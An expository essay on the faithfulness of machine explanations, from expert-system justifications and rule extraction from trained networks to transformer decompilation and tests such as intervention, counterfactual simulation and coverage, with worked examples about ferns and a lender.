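A system can also explain itself using only accurate statements but choose them for their effect on the user. EES's text planner, for example, can have the goal of persuading the user to follow a recommendation, and it does this by citing the most specific goal that the user seems to share.

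The group built only what Paris calls demonstration-size systems with EES. Besides the LISP adviser, these included prototypes for diagnosing faults in computer networks and for helping cardiologists in intensive care. The framework influenced later research, but few developers of practical expert systems adopted it. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998), think this is because it requires developers to write down abstract knowledge that the system doesn't need to reach its conclusions. They also point to a popular textbook on expert systems that stresses the importance of explanation twice in its introduction and never mentions it again in the remaining 600 pages.

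### Rebuilding the reasons afterwards

If developers won't record their reasons, a second program can try to supply them after the expert system has finished. Wick and Thompson argue for this in *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989) because traces suit the engineers who maintain a system much better than the people who use it. In their view, a good explanation for a user often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and add information to support the result. They therefore treat explaining a conclusion as a separate problem to solve. They developed the approach further in a journal article, *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992).

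Their system, Rex, is short for Reconstructive Explainer. According to Barzilay and colleagues, Rex leaves the expert system unchanged. After the expert system reaches a conclusion, Rex uses a separate representation of the subject to look for a causal chain from the case data to that conclusion.

The two lines can look quite different. In the imaginary houseplant program, they might run like this:

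| Line of reasoning (what the program did) | Line of explanation (what a separate program might build) |
|---|---|
| Asked about the leaves, which were yellow | The pot has no drainage hole |
| Asked about the pot and inferred that the soil stays wet | So the soil stayed wet and held little air |
| Applied Rule 12 and concluded that the roots are rotting (0.7) | So the roots died and began to rot |
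| Tried Rule 31, about grubs, which failed | So the plant could no longer feed its leaves, and they turned yellow |

The explanation on the right describes what happened to the plant in order, leaves out the grubs, and adds the air, which is not in Rule 12. Most owners would prefer it. It is also closer to how people explain themselves, since the physicians Clancey questioned had to reconstruct the reasons for their own rules. The method doesn't require redesigning the houseplant program, so it could work with systems whose rules came from habit and were never derived.

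A separate program can find good reasons for a conclusion that the expert system reached for bad ones. Suppose somebody once bought a batch of rotten ferns at a particular shop and added a rule that any fern from that shop has root rot. The expert system applies this rule to a new fern, which also has yellow leaves and stands in a pot without drainage. A reconstructive explainer that starts from the data and the diagnosis will build the same chain about air and roots, and the owner won't know that the diagnosis was based on the shop. The diagnosis may be right for this fern, but the system will also give it to the next customer, whose fern is healthy and well drained.

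The old Digitalis Advisor is a more realistic case. It reduced the dose for patients with myxedema because its developers had classified the disease as a sensitivity. A reconstructive explainer with up-to-date medical knowledge would presumably have justified the reduction on the grounds that these patients excrete the drug more slowly. That explanation would have been true and acceptable to any cardiologist, but it would have concealed the mistake that Swartout's group found.

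Swartout considered working backwards from a finished program to the principles behind it, which would have allowed him to explain programs not designed for explanation. He decided against it for two reasons. The analysing program would need as much knowledge as XPLAIN, and with that knowledge it could just as easily write a new program. The analysis would also be ambiguous, because different principles can lead to the same code. Swartout was considering a program's whole code, but the ambiguity is greater for single conclusions, which contain much less information about how the program reached them.

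The seriousness of the objection depends on how much of the original reasoning the explainer uses. Wick and Thompson describe an explanation that depends on the line of reasoning as well as on additional knowledge, so Rex was not meant to ignore what the expert system had done. Kühn and Birk later went further in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, with a program that explains plans for shaping parts on a lathe without relying on the planner's trace. It reconstructs "possible lines of reasoning" that may justify whatever feature of the plan the user asks about, but the planner may have reasoned differently. An engineer who wants to know whether a plan makes sense may not care how the planner arrived at it, since he can check the justification against what he knows about metal.

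Wick and Thompson's distinction between audiences suggests a partial reply to the objection. Engineers could keep the trace for finding faults, while users got the reconstructed version. That would protect an audit if the auditors read the trace, but it would do less for users. Southwick judged an explanation by whether it lets somebody act on a conclusion or refute it, and the fern's owner can't refute a rule about the shop if the explanation leaves it out.

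A reconstructive explainer could still be useful as a second opinion. If it can't find any chain from the data to the conclusion, either its knowledge has a gap or the expert system has made a mistake, and someone should investigate. This would have exposed the shop rule in the case of the healthy fern. If the explainer does find a chain, that is evidence that the conclusion is defensible, but hardly any evidence about the rules that produced it.

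### Filling in the explanation as the system runs

Barzilay and colleagues object to Rex on practical grounds, because its explainer has to repeat much of the expert system's reasoning to find causal chains, so somebody has to build and maintain that reasoning twice. They report that Wick argued on philosophical grounds against separating reasoning from explanation, but they think the two jobs need different people, one who knows the subject and another who knows how to communicate it.

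Their own design is a compromise in which a communication engineer builds a second model of the subject for explanation, and the expert system fills it in while it reasons. They tried this with the Security Assistant, a program that helps software engineers protect data. In one case the program recommends strict security measures at a site called Ramstein. According to the finished text, the measures prevent illegal local logins, which could give somebody illegal access and so let him modify a data file directly to substitute false data.

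The explanation has the causal order that Wick and Thompson wanted, but its contents come from the run itself, which makes it much harder to introduce an unrelated justification. The simplification still loses information. When the program reasons, it links a defence to its location, the damage it prevents, the places where it prevents that damage, and the kinds of damage that would cancel it. In the model used for explanation, the link connects only the defence and the damage. The engineers designed this model by studying how an expert would explain the program's reasoning to non-experts, so it should be easy to follow, but the simpler link leaves out what a user would need to know to see what could defeat the Ramstein measures.

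### Which explanations change people's minds

The designers of all these systems assumed that users would find a justification more convincing than a trace. L. Richard Ye and Paul Johnson tested this in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (1995). Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing. The system offered three types of explanation: a trace of its reasoning, a justification, and an account of its strategy. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's advice, and justifications changed their beliefs the most.

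The study had only twenty participants and used a simulated system, so the result calls for some caution, but it fits what Swartout's subjects asked for. Wallis and Shortliffe had listed persuading users to accept unexpected advice as one function of a good explanation. This evidence suggests that a designer who wants to persuade professionals should give them justifications.

The auditors were most persuaded by the type of explanation that somebody usually has to add from outside the system. Their change of belief measures how plausible they found an explanation, but it can't show whether the explanation was faithful, meaning that the reasons they read had played a part in the system's conclusion. A doctor who reads that low potassium raises automaticity has the same grounds for being convinced whether XPLAIN took the sentence from the program's derivation or a reconstructive explainer found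 it afterwards in a textbook.

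## Can rules be extracted from a trained network that was never given any?

Every system described so far contains knowledge that people wrote down as rules, facts or principles. A neural network can learn to diagnose without any of these. Its designers collect examples, such as a thousand ferns with their symptoms and the right diagnosis, and a training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights until most of its answers are correct. Because the trained network has no written rules, someone has to find rules in it before translating them into an explanation.

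The network consists of simple units joined by links, each with a weight that multiplies the signal it carries. A unit adds up the weighted signals it receives and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Some units take in the facts of the case and others give the answer. The hidden units in between have no names, and what they respond to depends on the training.

Here is an invented unit that fires when a fern has root rot:

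| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| a: the leaves are yellow | 3.0 |
| b: the soil is still wet after two days | 2.9 |
| c: the pot has no drainage hole | 3.1 |
| d: the soil smells sour | 2.7 |

The unit's threshold is 5.5. One symptom is never enough, but any two are, since even the weakest pair, b and d, adds up to 5.6. The rule "at least two of a, b, c and d" therefore describes the unit completely. This rule is easy to find because there are only four inputs, they all have labels, and their weights are nearly equal.

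### Fidelity

Researchers call a simpler, readable model that imitates another system's outputs a surrogate. Its fidelity measures how well it does this:

fidelity = (inputs on which the surrogate and the system give the same output) ÷ (all inputs tested)

Suppose somebody overlooks the smell and describes the root-rot unit as "at least two of a, b and c". Four yes-or-no inputs have 16 combinations. In three of them, the soil smells sour and exactly one other symptom is present, so the unit fires when under the rule it shouldn't. The rule matches the unit on the other 13, so its fidelity is 13/16, or 81%. The rule that uses all four symptoms matches on all 16.

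The figure depends on the inputs tested. If only one fern in ten had sour soil, and each of the other symptoms appeared independently in half the ferns, the three-symptom rule would match the unit on 96% of ferns.

Fidelity also differs from accuracy, which measures how closely a model's answers match the correct ones. A surrogate that answers correctly where the network makes a mistake is more accurate for it, but its fidelity is lower because its answer no longer matches the network's.

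### Reading the weights or querying the network

*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) uses the standard names for two approaches to extraction. Decompositional methods generate rules from the network's parameters, such as its weights, while pedagogical methods use only its behaviour. Methods that mix the two are called "eclectic". Adding up the weights of the root-rot unit was decompositional. A pedagogical method would run the 16 combinations through the network and look for a pattern in the outputs.

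The obvious way to read a unit's weights is to find every set of links that is enough to make it fire and write each set as a rule. That gives six rules for the root-rot unit, one for each pair of symptoms. The number of possible sets doubles with every extra link, so the method soon becomes impractical. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes an early attempt by Saito and Nakano on a network for medical diagnosis. They limited each rule to four conditions and still got more than 400 rules, about as many as MYCIN had in total, for just one of the network's 23 outputs. They had no names for the hidden units, so their rules went directly from inputs to outputs and left out any intermediate steps in the network.

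### The M-of-N method

Towell and Shavlik gave the network rules before training it, so its hidden units already had names. They kept the number of extracted rules down by looking for ones of the form "at least M of these N conditions".

One of their test problems was to recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. They took a set of rules from the biological literature, under which a promoter needs the right letters in two regions, about 10 and 35 positions before the gene starts, and a suitable twist in the DNA, labelled "conformation" in the rules. The rules were so strict that they recognised none of the 53 promoters in a set of 106 examples.

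A program called KBANN turns the rules into a network. Each conclusion becomes a unit, with a heavily weighted link for each of its conditions. KBANN also adds links with low weights, so that training can bring in conditions that the biologists left out. After training on the examples, the M-of-N method reads revised rules from the network in six steps:

1. Group the links into each unit by similar weight.
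2. Set every weight in a group to the group's average.
3. Remove groups that make no difference to whether the unit fires.
4. Retrain the thresholds while keeping the weights fixed.
5. Write each unit as a rule with weighted conditions and a threshold.
6. Where possible, replace the weights with "at least M of N".

Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit with seven links. Four have an average weight of 1.1 and three an average of 6.1. One strong link and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, while two strong links alone add up to 12.2. The threshold lies between these totals, so the weak links can never affect the result. The method deletes them and produces the rule "at least two of the three".

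If the method put all four links of the root-rot unit in one group, each would get a weight of 2.925. Any two weights together would exceed 5.5, but one alone would not, so a single rule would replace the six pairs.

The trained promoter network had about 3,000 links, and the published extraction reduces it to nine rules. The conformation rule is gone because the network had learned to ignore it. The original rules required every letter to match, but the new ones accept partial matches, and one needs only three of five letters. Several rules are still weighted sums that the method could not simplify. Towell and Shavlik call the set "somewhat murky", though far easier to understand than the network.

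They also tested the method on splice junctions, the boundaries of the stretches of DNA that a cell cuts out when it makes a protein. On the training examples, the extracted rules agreed with the networks this often:

| Problem | All examples | Where the network was right | Where the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Promoters | 99% | 98% | 10% |

(The promoter row must contain a small error, since no average of 98% and 10% can be 99%.)

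The last column matters most for an audit. The expert in Davis's session with TEIRESIAS started from a wrong diagnosis and traced it back through the rules. The promoter rules usually gave the right answer where the network had given the wrong one, so tracing back through them would not explain the network's mistake. This has little effect on the overall fidelity because the networks made few mistakes on their training examples.

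On new splice-junction examples, the extracted rules were slightly more accurate than the network itself. Towell and Shavlik think extraction removes quirks the network picked up from its training examples. Removing them helps biologists who want better rules, but makes it harder to find out why the network went wrong.

The extracted rules also reuse the biologists' labels, assuming that training has not much changed what each unit responds to. Towell and Shavlik found that meanings were usually stable, but they list large shifts as a limitation. Starting with rules can also harm learning. On one artificial problem, they corrupted the starting rules in 15 ways, and in seven cases the network could not learn even its training examples.

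The M-of-N method works on networks that began with rules. Towell and Shavlik state that the network must be comprehensible from the start.

### TREPAN

Their colleague Mark Craven worked with Shavlik on TREPAN, a method without this restriction. *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes the method, which does not use the network's weights. It queries the network and builds a decision tree, a branching series of tests in which each path ends in an answer.

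TREPAN first replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers, since its aim is to imitate the network. It then grows the tree from the top. At each step it picks the end of the branch where another test could improve fidelity most, using this score:

score = (share of inputs that reach this point) × (1 − fidelity at this point)

Suppose 40% of patients reach one point in the tree, where it agrees with the network 90% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it agrees only half the time. Multiplying the share of patients by the rate of disagreement gives scores of 0.04 and 0.05, so TREPAN extends the tree at the second point, even though fewer patients reach it.

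To choose a test at any point in the tree, TREPAN needs many examples that reach that point. An ordinary tree-building program runs short of examples further down the tree because each test divides the data again, but TREPAN can generate more. If the path so far requires a patient over 60 with chest pain, it generates patients who meet both conditions, draws their other features at random from the range in the training data, and records the network's outputs. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each test.

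Craven and Shavlik's Trepan algorithm extracts a decision tree from a trained network. To build each test in the tree, it starts with the best single condition and tries to improve it by adding others, so "chest pain" might become "at least two of chest pain, high blood pressure and an abnormal heart trace". A branch ends when the network almost always gives the same answer to cases that reach it. Craven and Shavlik also limited each tree to 15 tests.

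They tried TREPAN on four problems:

| Problem | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Tree's fidelity | Tests in the tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

All these figures come from examples outside the network's training data. The trees built to imitate the network were also more accurate than those that C4.5, a standard program, built directly from the data. On heart disease, C4.5's accuracy was 71.0%.

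The table also gives a rough estimate of how many of the network's mistakes the tree reproduced. A DNA sequence either is a promoter or isn't, so whenever the tree and the network disagreed, one of them was right. The figures imply that the network was wrong on about nine promoter examples in every hundred, and that the tree reproduced only about two-fifths of those mistakes. The same calculation for the votes, where the answer is one of two parties, gives more than four-fifths. A tree can therefore reproduce most of a network's mistakes, but researchers have to measure this separately from overall fidelity.

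TREPAN works with any system that answers queries, and Craven and Shavlik point out that it would work just as well on models that are not neural networks. However, the tree it produces only predicts the network's answer and doesn't show how the hidden units produce it.

### Short rules and rival rules

Craven and Shavlik limited the size of their trees because describing some networks with high fidelity would take a very large one. The root-rot unit shows the same trade on a small scale:

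| Surrogate for the root-rot unit | Symptoms mentioned | Inputs matched | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always root rot | 0 | 11 of 16 | 69% |
| a or b | 2 | 13 of 16 | 81% |
| At least two of a, b, c | 3 | 13 of 16 | 81% |
| At least two of a, b, c, d | 4 | 16 of 16 | 100% |

In this example, adding one more symptom achieves perfect fidelity. In a network with thousands of links, each small gain in fidelity may require many more rules, and the surrogate can end up as hard to read as the network.

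Two of these rules have the same fidelity but give different reasons. The unit fires for a fern that has wet soil (b), a pot without drainage (c) and no other symptoms, as both rules correctly predict. The rule "a or b" explains this by the wet soil alone, whereas the rule "at least two of a, b, c" explains it by the wet soil and the lack of drainage together.

The difference matters once the owner acts on the explanation. If she moves the fern to a pot with a drainage hole while the soil is still wet, the weighted sum falls from 6.0 to 2.9 and the unit stops firing. Someone relying on the rule "a or b" would expect the diagnosis to stay the same. She could not have foreseen this error from the fidelity figure, because both rules score 13 out of 16. They go wrong on different inputs, and their reasons can differ even when both are right.

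A main use of surrogates today is to answer questions about what would change a decision. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that answers such questions about a decision tree, which may be the model itself or a surrogate for another model. In the paper's example, a tree uses the room's temperature and the warmth added by a heater to predict whether a cup of water is liquid. If the room is at −10 °C and a user asks for every heater setting that gives liquid water, the tool returns a range from 10 to 110 degrees, whereas an ordinary explanation would cover only one setting at a time.

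State and colleagues define a surrogate tree's fidelity at each end point, as the estimated probability that the original model gives the same answer for cases that arrive there. This is more useful to the owner of a particular fern than an average over all ferns, since a tree with 94% fidelity overall may do much worse on one branch. They also state that reasoning about the tree can replace reasoning about the original model only if fidelity is high. If the surrogate were "a or b", conclusions drawn with their tool would be correct for that rule, but it would not be the rule the original model follows.

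### Exact translations of small transformers

Recent work on extraction focuses on transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in layers. Each layer contains attention heads. For every token, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier token and gathers information from them in proportion to those weights.

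In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) come closest to translating a network the way MYCIN's designers translated rules. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They prove that a transformer of a certain type has an exact equivalent in their version of RASP if the step that rescales numbers between layers can be replaced by a simpler one. The equivalent program can be worked out from the weights.

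A program that exactly reproduces a trained network can be too long to read. Huang and colleagues trained two small transformers to find the most frequent letter in a string. The one-layer model translated into 56 lines and the four-layer model into 16,201,616. After they removed every part that had little effect on the output, both programs shrank to three lines. The short program counts how often each letter has occurred and passes the counts directly to the output, so the letter with the highest count is the answer.

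Rules can be extracted from a trained network that was never given any, at least for small networks and simple tasks. But the short program only approximates the network, and the program that reproduces it exactly is unreadable. Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program agreed with the network on at least 90% of inputs, counting an input only if every prediction in it matched.

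Whether rules could be extracted depended heavily on how the network had learned its task. The networks were trained on inputs of fewer than 50 symbols and tested on inputs of up to 150. Extraction never produced a short program from networks that failed on the longer inputs. For networks that handled them, it produced short programs for all eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and for nine of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by strict rules, such as correctly nested brackets).

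Huang and colleagues think that the failing networks contain tangled shortcuts rather than a short program. That is plausible, but extraction also failed on five formal languages where the networks performed well, so the method itself has gaps. Auditors would still have a problem, because the method can't explain the networks most likely to go wrong, though a failed extraction might at least serve as a warning.

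They did not test the method on language models. They doubt that a whole language model would fit into a simple program, given the variety of its training data, but think it may contain small programs for particular tasks.

### Rules for parts of a language model

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues looked for rules in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. A head's activations are long lists of numbers, so they first used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break these into features, or patterns that recur across many texts. Researchers usually work out what a feature responds to by reading passages that activate it strongly. Friedman and colleagues instead used the head's weights to find pairs of an earlier token and the current token that affect the feature.

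| Type of rule | Example from GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Skip-gram | "If" earlier in the text, followed later by "then", activates a feature |
| Absence | A feature responds to "://" followed by "com", but less so if "twitter" has appeared |
| Counting | A feature tends to be stronger when "games" appears several times |

Absence rules are hard to discover from examples. Someone reading the passages that most activate the web-address feature would see many addresses but have no reason to suspect that Twitter matters. Friedman and colleagues found signs of such rules in more than a quarter of features, even in the first layer. They tested this by adding the distracting words to the start of passages, and each extra copy weakened the features.

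They report that about 100 skip-gram rules per feature describe most features well. That is a lot for one feature of one head, given that MYCIN's entire knowledge base had fewer than 500 rules. The test was also fairly easy. For each feature, the rules had to separate the 100 passages that activated it most from 100 that did not activate it at all, so the test included no borderline cases. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules still described them less well. The rules also state their conditions in terms of other features, which are easy to match to words in the first layer but not in later ones.

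Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, treat each attention head more as TREPAN treats a network. They recorded which tokens a head attended to in simple children's stories, gave a summary of the results to the language model Claude Sonnet 4, and had it write a Python program that predicts the attention pattern from the text alone. They did this for every head in four models, the largest of which was Llama-3B. The 1,664 programs cost about $150.

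Attention is a matter of degree, so they scored each program by how much its predicted attention weights overlapped with the real ones, instead of counting matches. For each pair of tokens, they took the smaller and the larger of the two weights, then divided the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token and 0.2 on the previous one, and the program predicts all of it on the first, the score is 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or 67%.

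The program written for a given head often matched it poorly, with an average score of 46% in GPT-2. Hayes and colleagues therefore tried every program on every head, and for 96% of GPT-2's heads the best program was one written for another head. This raised the average to 69% according to the main text, or 61% according to the appendix. Either way, a program's match with a head came mostly from searching a large collection, and many of the high-scoring programs are simple and attend mainly to the first token.

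Hayes and colleagues measured overlap and also ran the models with programs in place of attention heads. When they replaced the best-matching heads first, they could replace 30–40% of the heads without making the models do significantly worse on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do.

Their own comparison makes this hard to accept. When they deleted the same heads instead of replacing them with programs, GPT-2 did about as well on the questions until roughly half its heads were gone, and TinyLlama until about a third were. If a head does little, a program can replace it without explaining anything. The evidence is better for Llama-3B, where programs did less damage than deletion. Programs of the wrong type did enormous damage in all the models tested, so the choice of program matters.

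A substantial share of heads scored below 60% even with the best program, and the fit was poor for most heads in BERT, the fourth model. The programs also cover only which tokens a head attends to. The original weights still determined what information the head passed on from those tokens, and everything the model did outside its attention heads.

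## How can one tell whether an explanation is faithful?

Suppose a lender's system decides loan applications by postcode alone. An auditor who can't see inside it fits a surrogate to its decisions and gets a simple rule: approve anyone who earns at least £30,000. For 100 recent applicants, the system and the rule compare like this:

| | Earns £30,000 or more (rule approves) | Earns less (rule refuses) |
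|---|---|---|
| Postcode the system approves | 57 | 3 |
| Postcode the system refuses | 2 | 38 |

The rule matches the system on 95 of the 100 applicants, so its fidelity is 95%. But the system does not use income in its decisions. The rule does well only because people with higher incomes tend to live in the approved postcodes. If an applicant from a refused postcode doubled her salary, the system would still refuse her.

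An explanation can have perfect fidelity, matching the system's decision in every case, and still give the wrong reason every time. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves this with two features that always have the same value. The system tests one and the explanation tests the other, so they never disagree.

They also built a realistic case from the records of about 32,000 defendants whom American courts had released on bail. Their system predicted who would flee or commit another crime. It used race and gender, but ignored whether a defendant had been in jail before or had missed a court date. Lakkaraju and Bastani fitted three explanations to it and asked 41 law students whether they would trust the system enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the system's own rules or one of the explanations:

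| What the student saw | Fidelity | Students who would trust the system |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, past jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with past jail and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too wide to be due to chance. The students trusted the system when the explanation left out race and gender, even though they had read a warning that the explanations showed only correlations.

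A surrogate can also rely on a variable that the system doesn't use. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes an analysis of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The analysts fitted their own model to the scores, found that race carried weight in it, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. That doesn't follow, because race could carry weight in their model even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

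### Intervention

Finding out whether income or postcode drives the lender's decisions requires separating their effects. An intervention test does this by changing or deleting one factor, keeping everything else the same, and running the system again.

If the auditor moved each applicant's income to the other side of £30,000 and kept the postcode, none of the 100 decisions would change. If she instead kept the income and swapped approved postcodes with refused ones, all 100 would change.

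In a rule-based system, someone checking an explanation can also change the rules, as Davis did when he deleted one to create the fault in Albert Hall's case. In a neural network, researchers remove patterns from the activations.

*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that classify images. For each class, such as rabbits, it looks for 25 recurring patterns, or "concepts", whose weighted sum approximates the network's activations. It adjusts the concepts so that the network makes nearly the same predictions from this sum as from the original activations. Two earlier methods, ICE and CRAFT, lack that adjustment. People can see what a concept stands for by looking at the parts of images that activate it most. For rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head as the most important concept, while FACE ranked the fur first.

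To test a ranking, Bhusal and colleagues set the most important concept to zero, rebuild the activations from the rest, and have the network classify the images again. They then delete the top two concepts, the top three, and so on. If there are r concepts, A₀ is the accuracy before any deletion, and Aₖ is the accuracy after deleting the top k, the score is

deletion score = [(A₀ − A₁) + (A₀ − A₂) + … + (A₀ − Aᵣ)] ÷ (r + 1)

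Suppose there are four concepts, and deleting them in order takes the accuracy from 100% to 40%, 10%, 0% and 0%. The score is (0.6 + 0.9 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 0.70. A worse ranking of the same concepts might take the accuracy to 90%, 80%, 50% and 0%, which scores 0.36. Bhusal and colleagues also run the test in reverse, adding concepts to a blank representation in order of importance and measuring how fast the accuracy recovers.

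These are the results for ResNet-34, a standard image classifier:

| Images | Test | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (general photographs) | Deletion | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| | Insertion | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | Deletion | 0.632 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| | Insertion | 0.883 | 0.861 | 0.971 |
| CelebA (faces) | Deletion | 0.365 | 0.604 | 0.635 |
| | Insertion | 0.910 | 0.953 | 0.971 |

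With 25 concepts the deletion score can't exceed 25/26, or about 0.96, so FACE comes close to the maximum on the first two sets. The test somewhat favours FACE, because it measures predictions made from the concepts, and FACE's concepts were selected partly to preserve those predictions. The test also deletes concepts from the rebuilt activations, so it leaves out anything in the original activations that the 25 concepts miss. Bhusal and colleagues used only images that the network had classified correctly, so we can learn little from the scores about its mistakes.

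More generally, a deletion test can miss a check that the system uses if another check backs it up. Suppose the lender's system refuses anyone whose postcode or telephone area code is on a blacklist, and applicants who fail one check nearly always fail the other. If the auditor deletes the postcode check, almost every decision stays the same, and she might conclude that postcodes don't matter.

Language models can also compensate for deleted parts. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers delete one layer of attention heads, a later layer appears to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) points out that this makes it unclear whether the deleted part was irrelevant or was important but had a substitute. The problem is limited because the repair is usually incomplete and a few parts matter far more than the rest, so those few still stand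 out, though parts of moderate importance are easier to misjudge.

One remedy is to delete several parts together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes removing a chosen set of parts and then looking for others that have become important as a result. In the lender's system, this would mean deleting the postcode check and then testing the area code. Another remedy is to weaken a part gradually. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that a single deletion can't distinguish a backup that switches on when the main part fails from one that was responding all along, in proportion to its input.

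### Counterfactual simulation

A faithful explanation should help people predict what the system will do in other cases. In a counterfactual simulation test, an observer sees an input, the system's decision, and an altered version of the input, and predicts the decision on the altered version. The observer does this with and without the explanation, and the difference in accuracy measures how much the explanation helped:

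gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

An observer who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

A score of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative score means it misled the observer. Mayne and colleagues use the measure on language models' explanations of their own answers and find that these explanations help somewhat.

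The result for the lender depends on how the auditor alters the applications. Suppose an observer predicts 60 of 100 decisions correctly without an explanation, and then learns that the system approves anyone who earns £30,000:

| Altered applications | Correct with the explanation | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other real applicants, in the same proportions as before | 95 | +35 points | +0.88 |
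| The same applicants with only their income moved across £30,000 | 5 | −55 points | −1.38 |

The explanation passes the test on real applicants because those with higher incomes mostly live in approved postcodes. It fails when only the income changes, because the observer expects the decision to change too, but the system decides by postcode and its decision stays the same. The five correct predictions are for applicants whose decisions the income rule predicted incorrectly before the change.

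Mayne and colleagues warn against altered inputs that are incoherent, such as a medical record with contradictory entries, and against inputs so different from the original that the observer needs other knowledge to predict the model's answer. For example, an explanation of why a model answers that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea won't help an observer predict whether it will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, unless the observer knows what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. They consider changing one feature at a time too narrow because it misses how features work together. They use real records that differ from the original in one or two features.

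Using real records keeps the cases realistic, but it also preserves the correlations that let a wrong explanation pass the test. An auditor of the lender would need some applications in which only the income changes, even if few real applicants would match them.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran simulation tests with 32 undergraduates, who predicted how networks would classify film reviews and people's incomes. They used equal numbers of cases that the network got right and wrong, so that the students couldn't do well just by working out the true answer. They tested five explanation methods. LIME, which approximates a system around one input with a weighted sum of features, raised the students' accuracy on the income data by 11 points. A method that compares each case with similar known cases raised their accuracy on altered inputs by nearly 10 points. None of the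 other effects was statistically clear. Across 20 such comparisons, chance alone would produce about one apparent success on average, so these two results are modest evidence.

The students also rated how well each explanation revealed the reasons for the network's behaviour, but their ratings did not predict which explanations helped them with altered inputs. They gave some of the highest ratings to a combination of several methods, but this combination did not clearly improve their predictions.

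The test's result also depends on the observer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained language models to explain their own behaviour and used five other models as observers. The trained explanations helped the weaker observers and misled the stronger ones. A weak observer has more to gain from a partly correct explanation, while a strong observer may replace a good guess with a confident but wrong answer. An auditor should therefore choose observers who resemble the people who will use the explanation.

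### Coverage

An explanation can be accurate and still leave out most of what the system does. Several methods measure how much an explanation covers.

The simplest measure is the number of cases to which at least one of the explanation's rules applies. The method that Lakkaraju and Bastani adapted for their bail explanations is designed to maximize this number. The lender's income rule covers every case, because everybody earns either more or less than £30,000. Counting cases shows only where the explanation makes no prediction.

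It is more informative to compare the factors in the explanation with the factors that the system uses. *s-LIME* (2022) gives two measures for this:

recall = factors both used and cited ÷ factors the system uses

precision = factors both used and cited ÷ factors the explanation cites

The lender's system uses only the postcode, and the explanation cites only income, so its precision and recall are both 0. If the explanation cited postcode and income, its recall would be 1 and its precision 1/2. Both measures are necessary, since an explanation that listed every box on the application form would have perfect recall.

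The auditor needs to know which factors the system uses before she can calculate either score. She can read them off MYCIN's rules, but for a network she has to find them by intervention, and she may miss any factor that has a backup.

Coverage can also vary between groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) compares how well surrogates match a system for different groups, and finds gaps of up to 13.5%. The lender's surrogate is wrong about two well-paid applicants with refused postcodes, only 2% of the total. But they are the ones most likely to ask why the lender refused them, and the surrogate doesn't reproduce those refusals.

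### When the tests disagree

An auditor who runs several tests may find that each of them favours a different explanation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give an example with a model that uses four features and produces a score of 20. They compare three explanations of that score, each of which ranks a different pair of features highest, using three published criteria:

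| Highest-ranked features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation does best on each of three criteria. Infidelity measures how far an explanation's numbers are from the actual changes in the score, here when the tester removes one feature at a time. Sufficiency is how much of the score disappears if only the top two features remain, and comprehensiveness is how much disappears if the tester deletes those two.

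Removing feature 3 alone lowers the score by 2, and removing feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19, because each largely makes up for the loss of the other. The infidelity test never removes the two together, so it misses this effect even though the measurements are correct.

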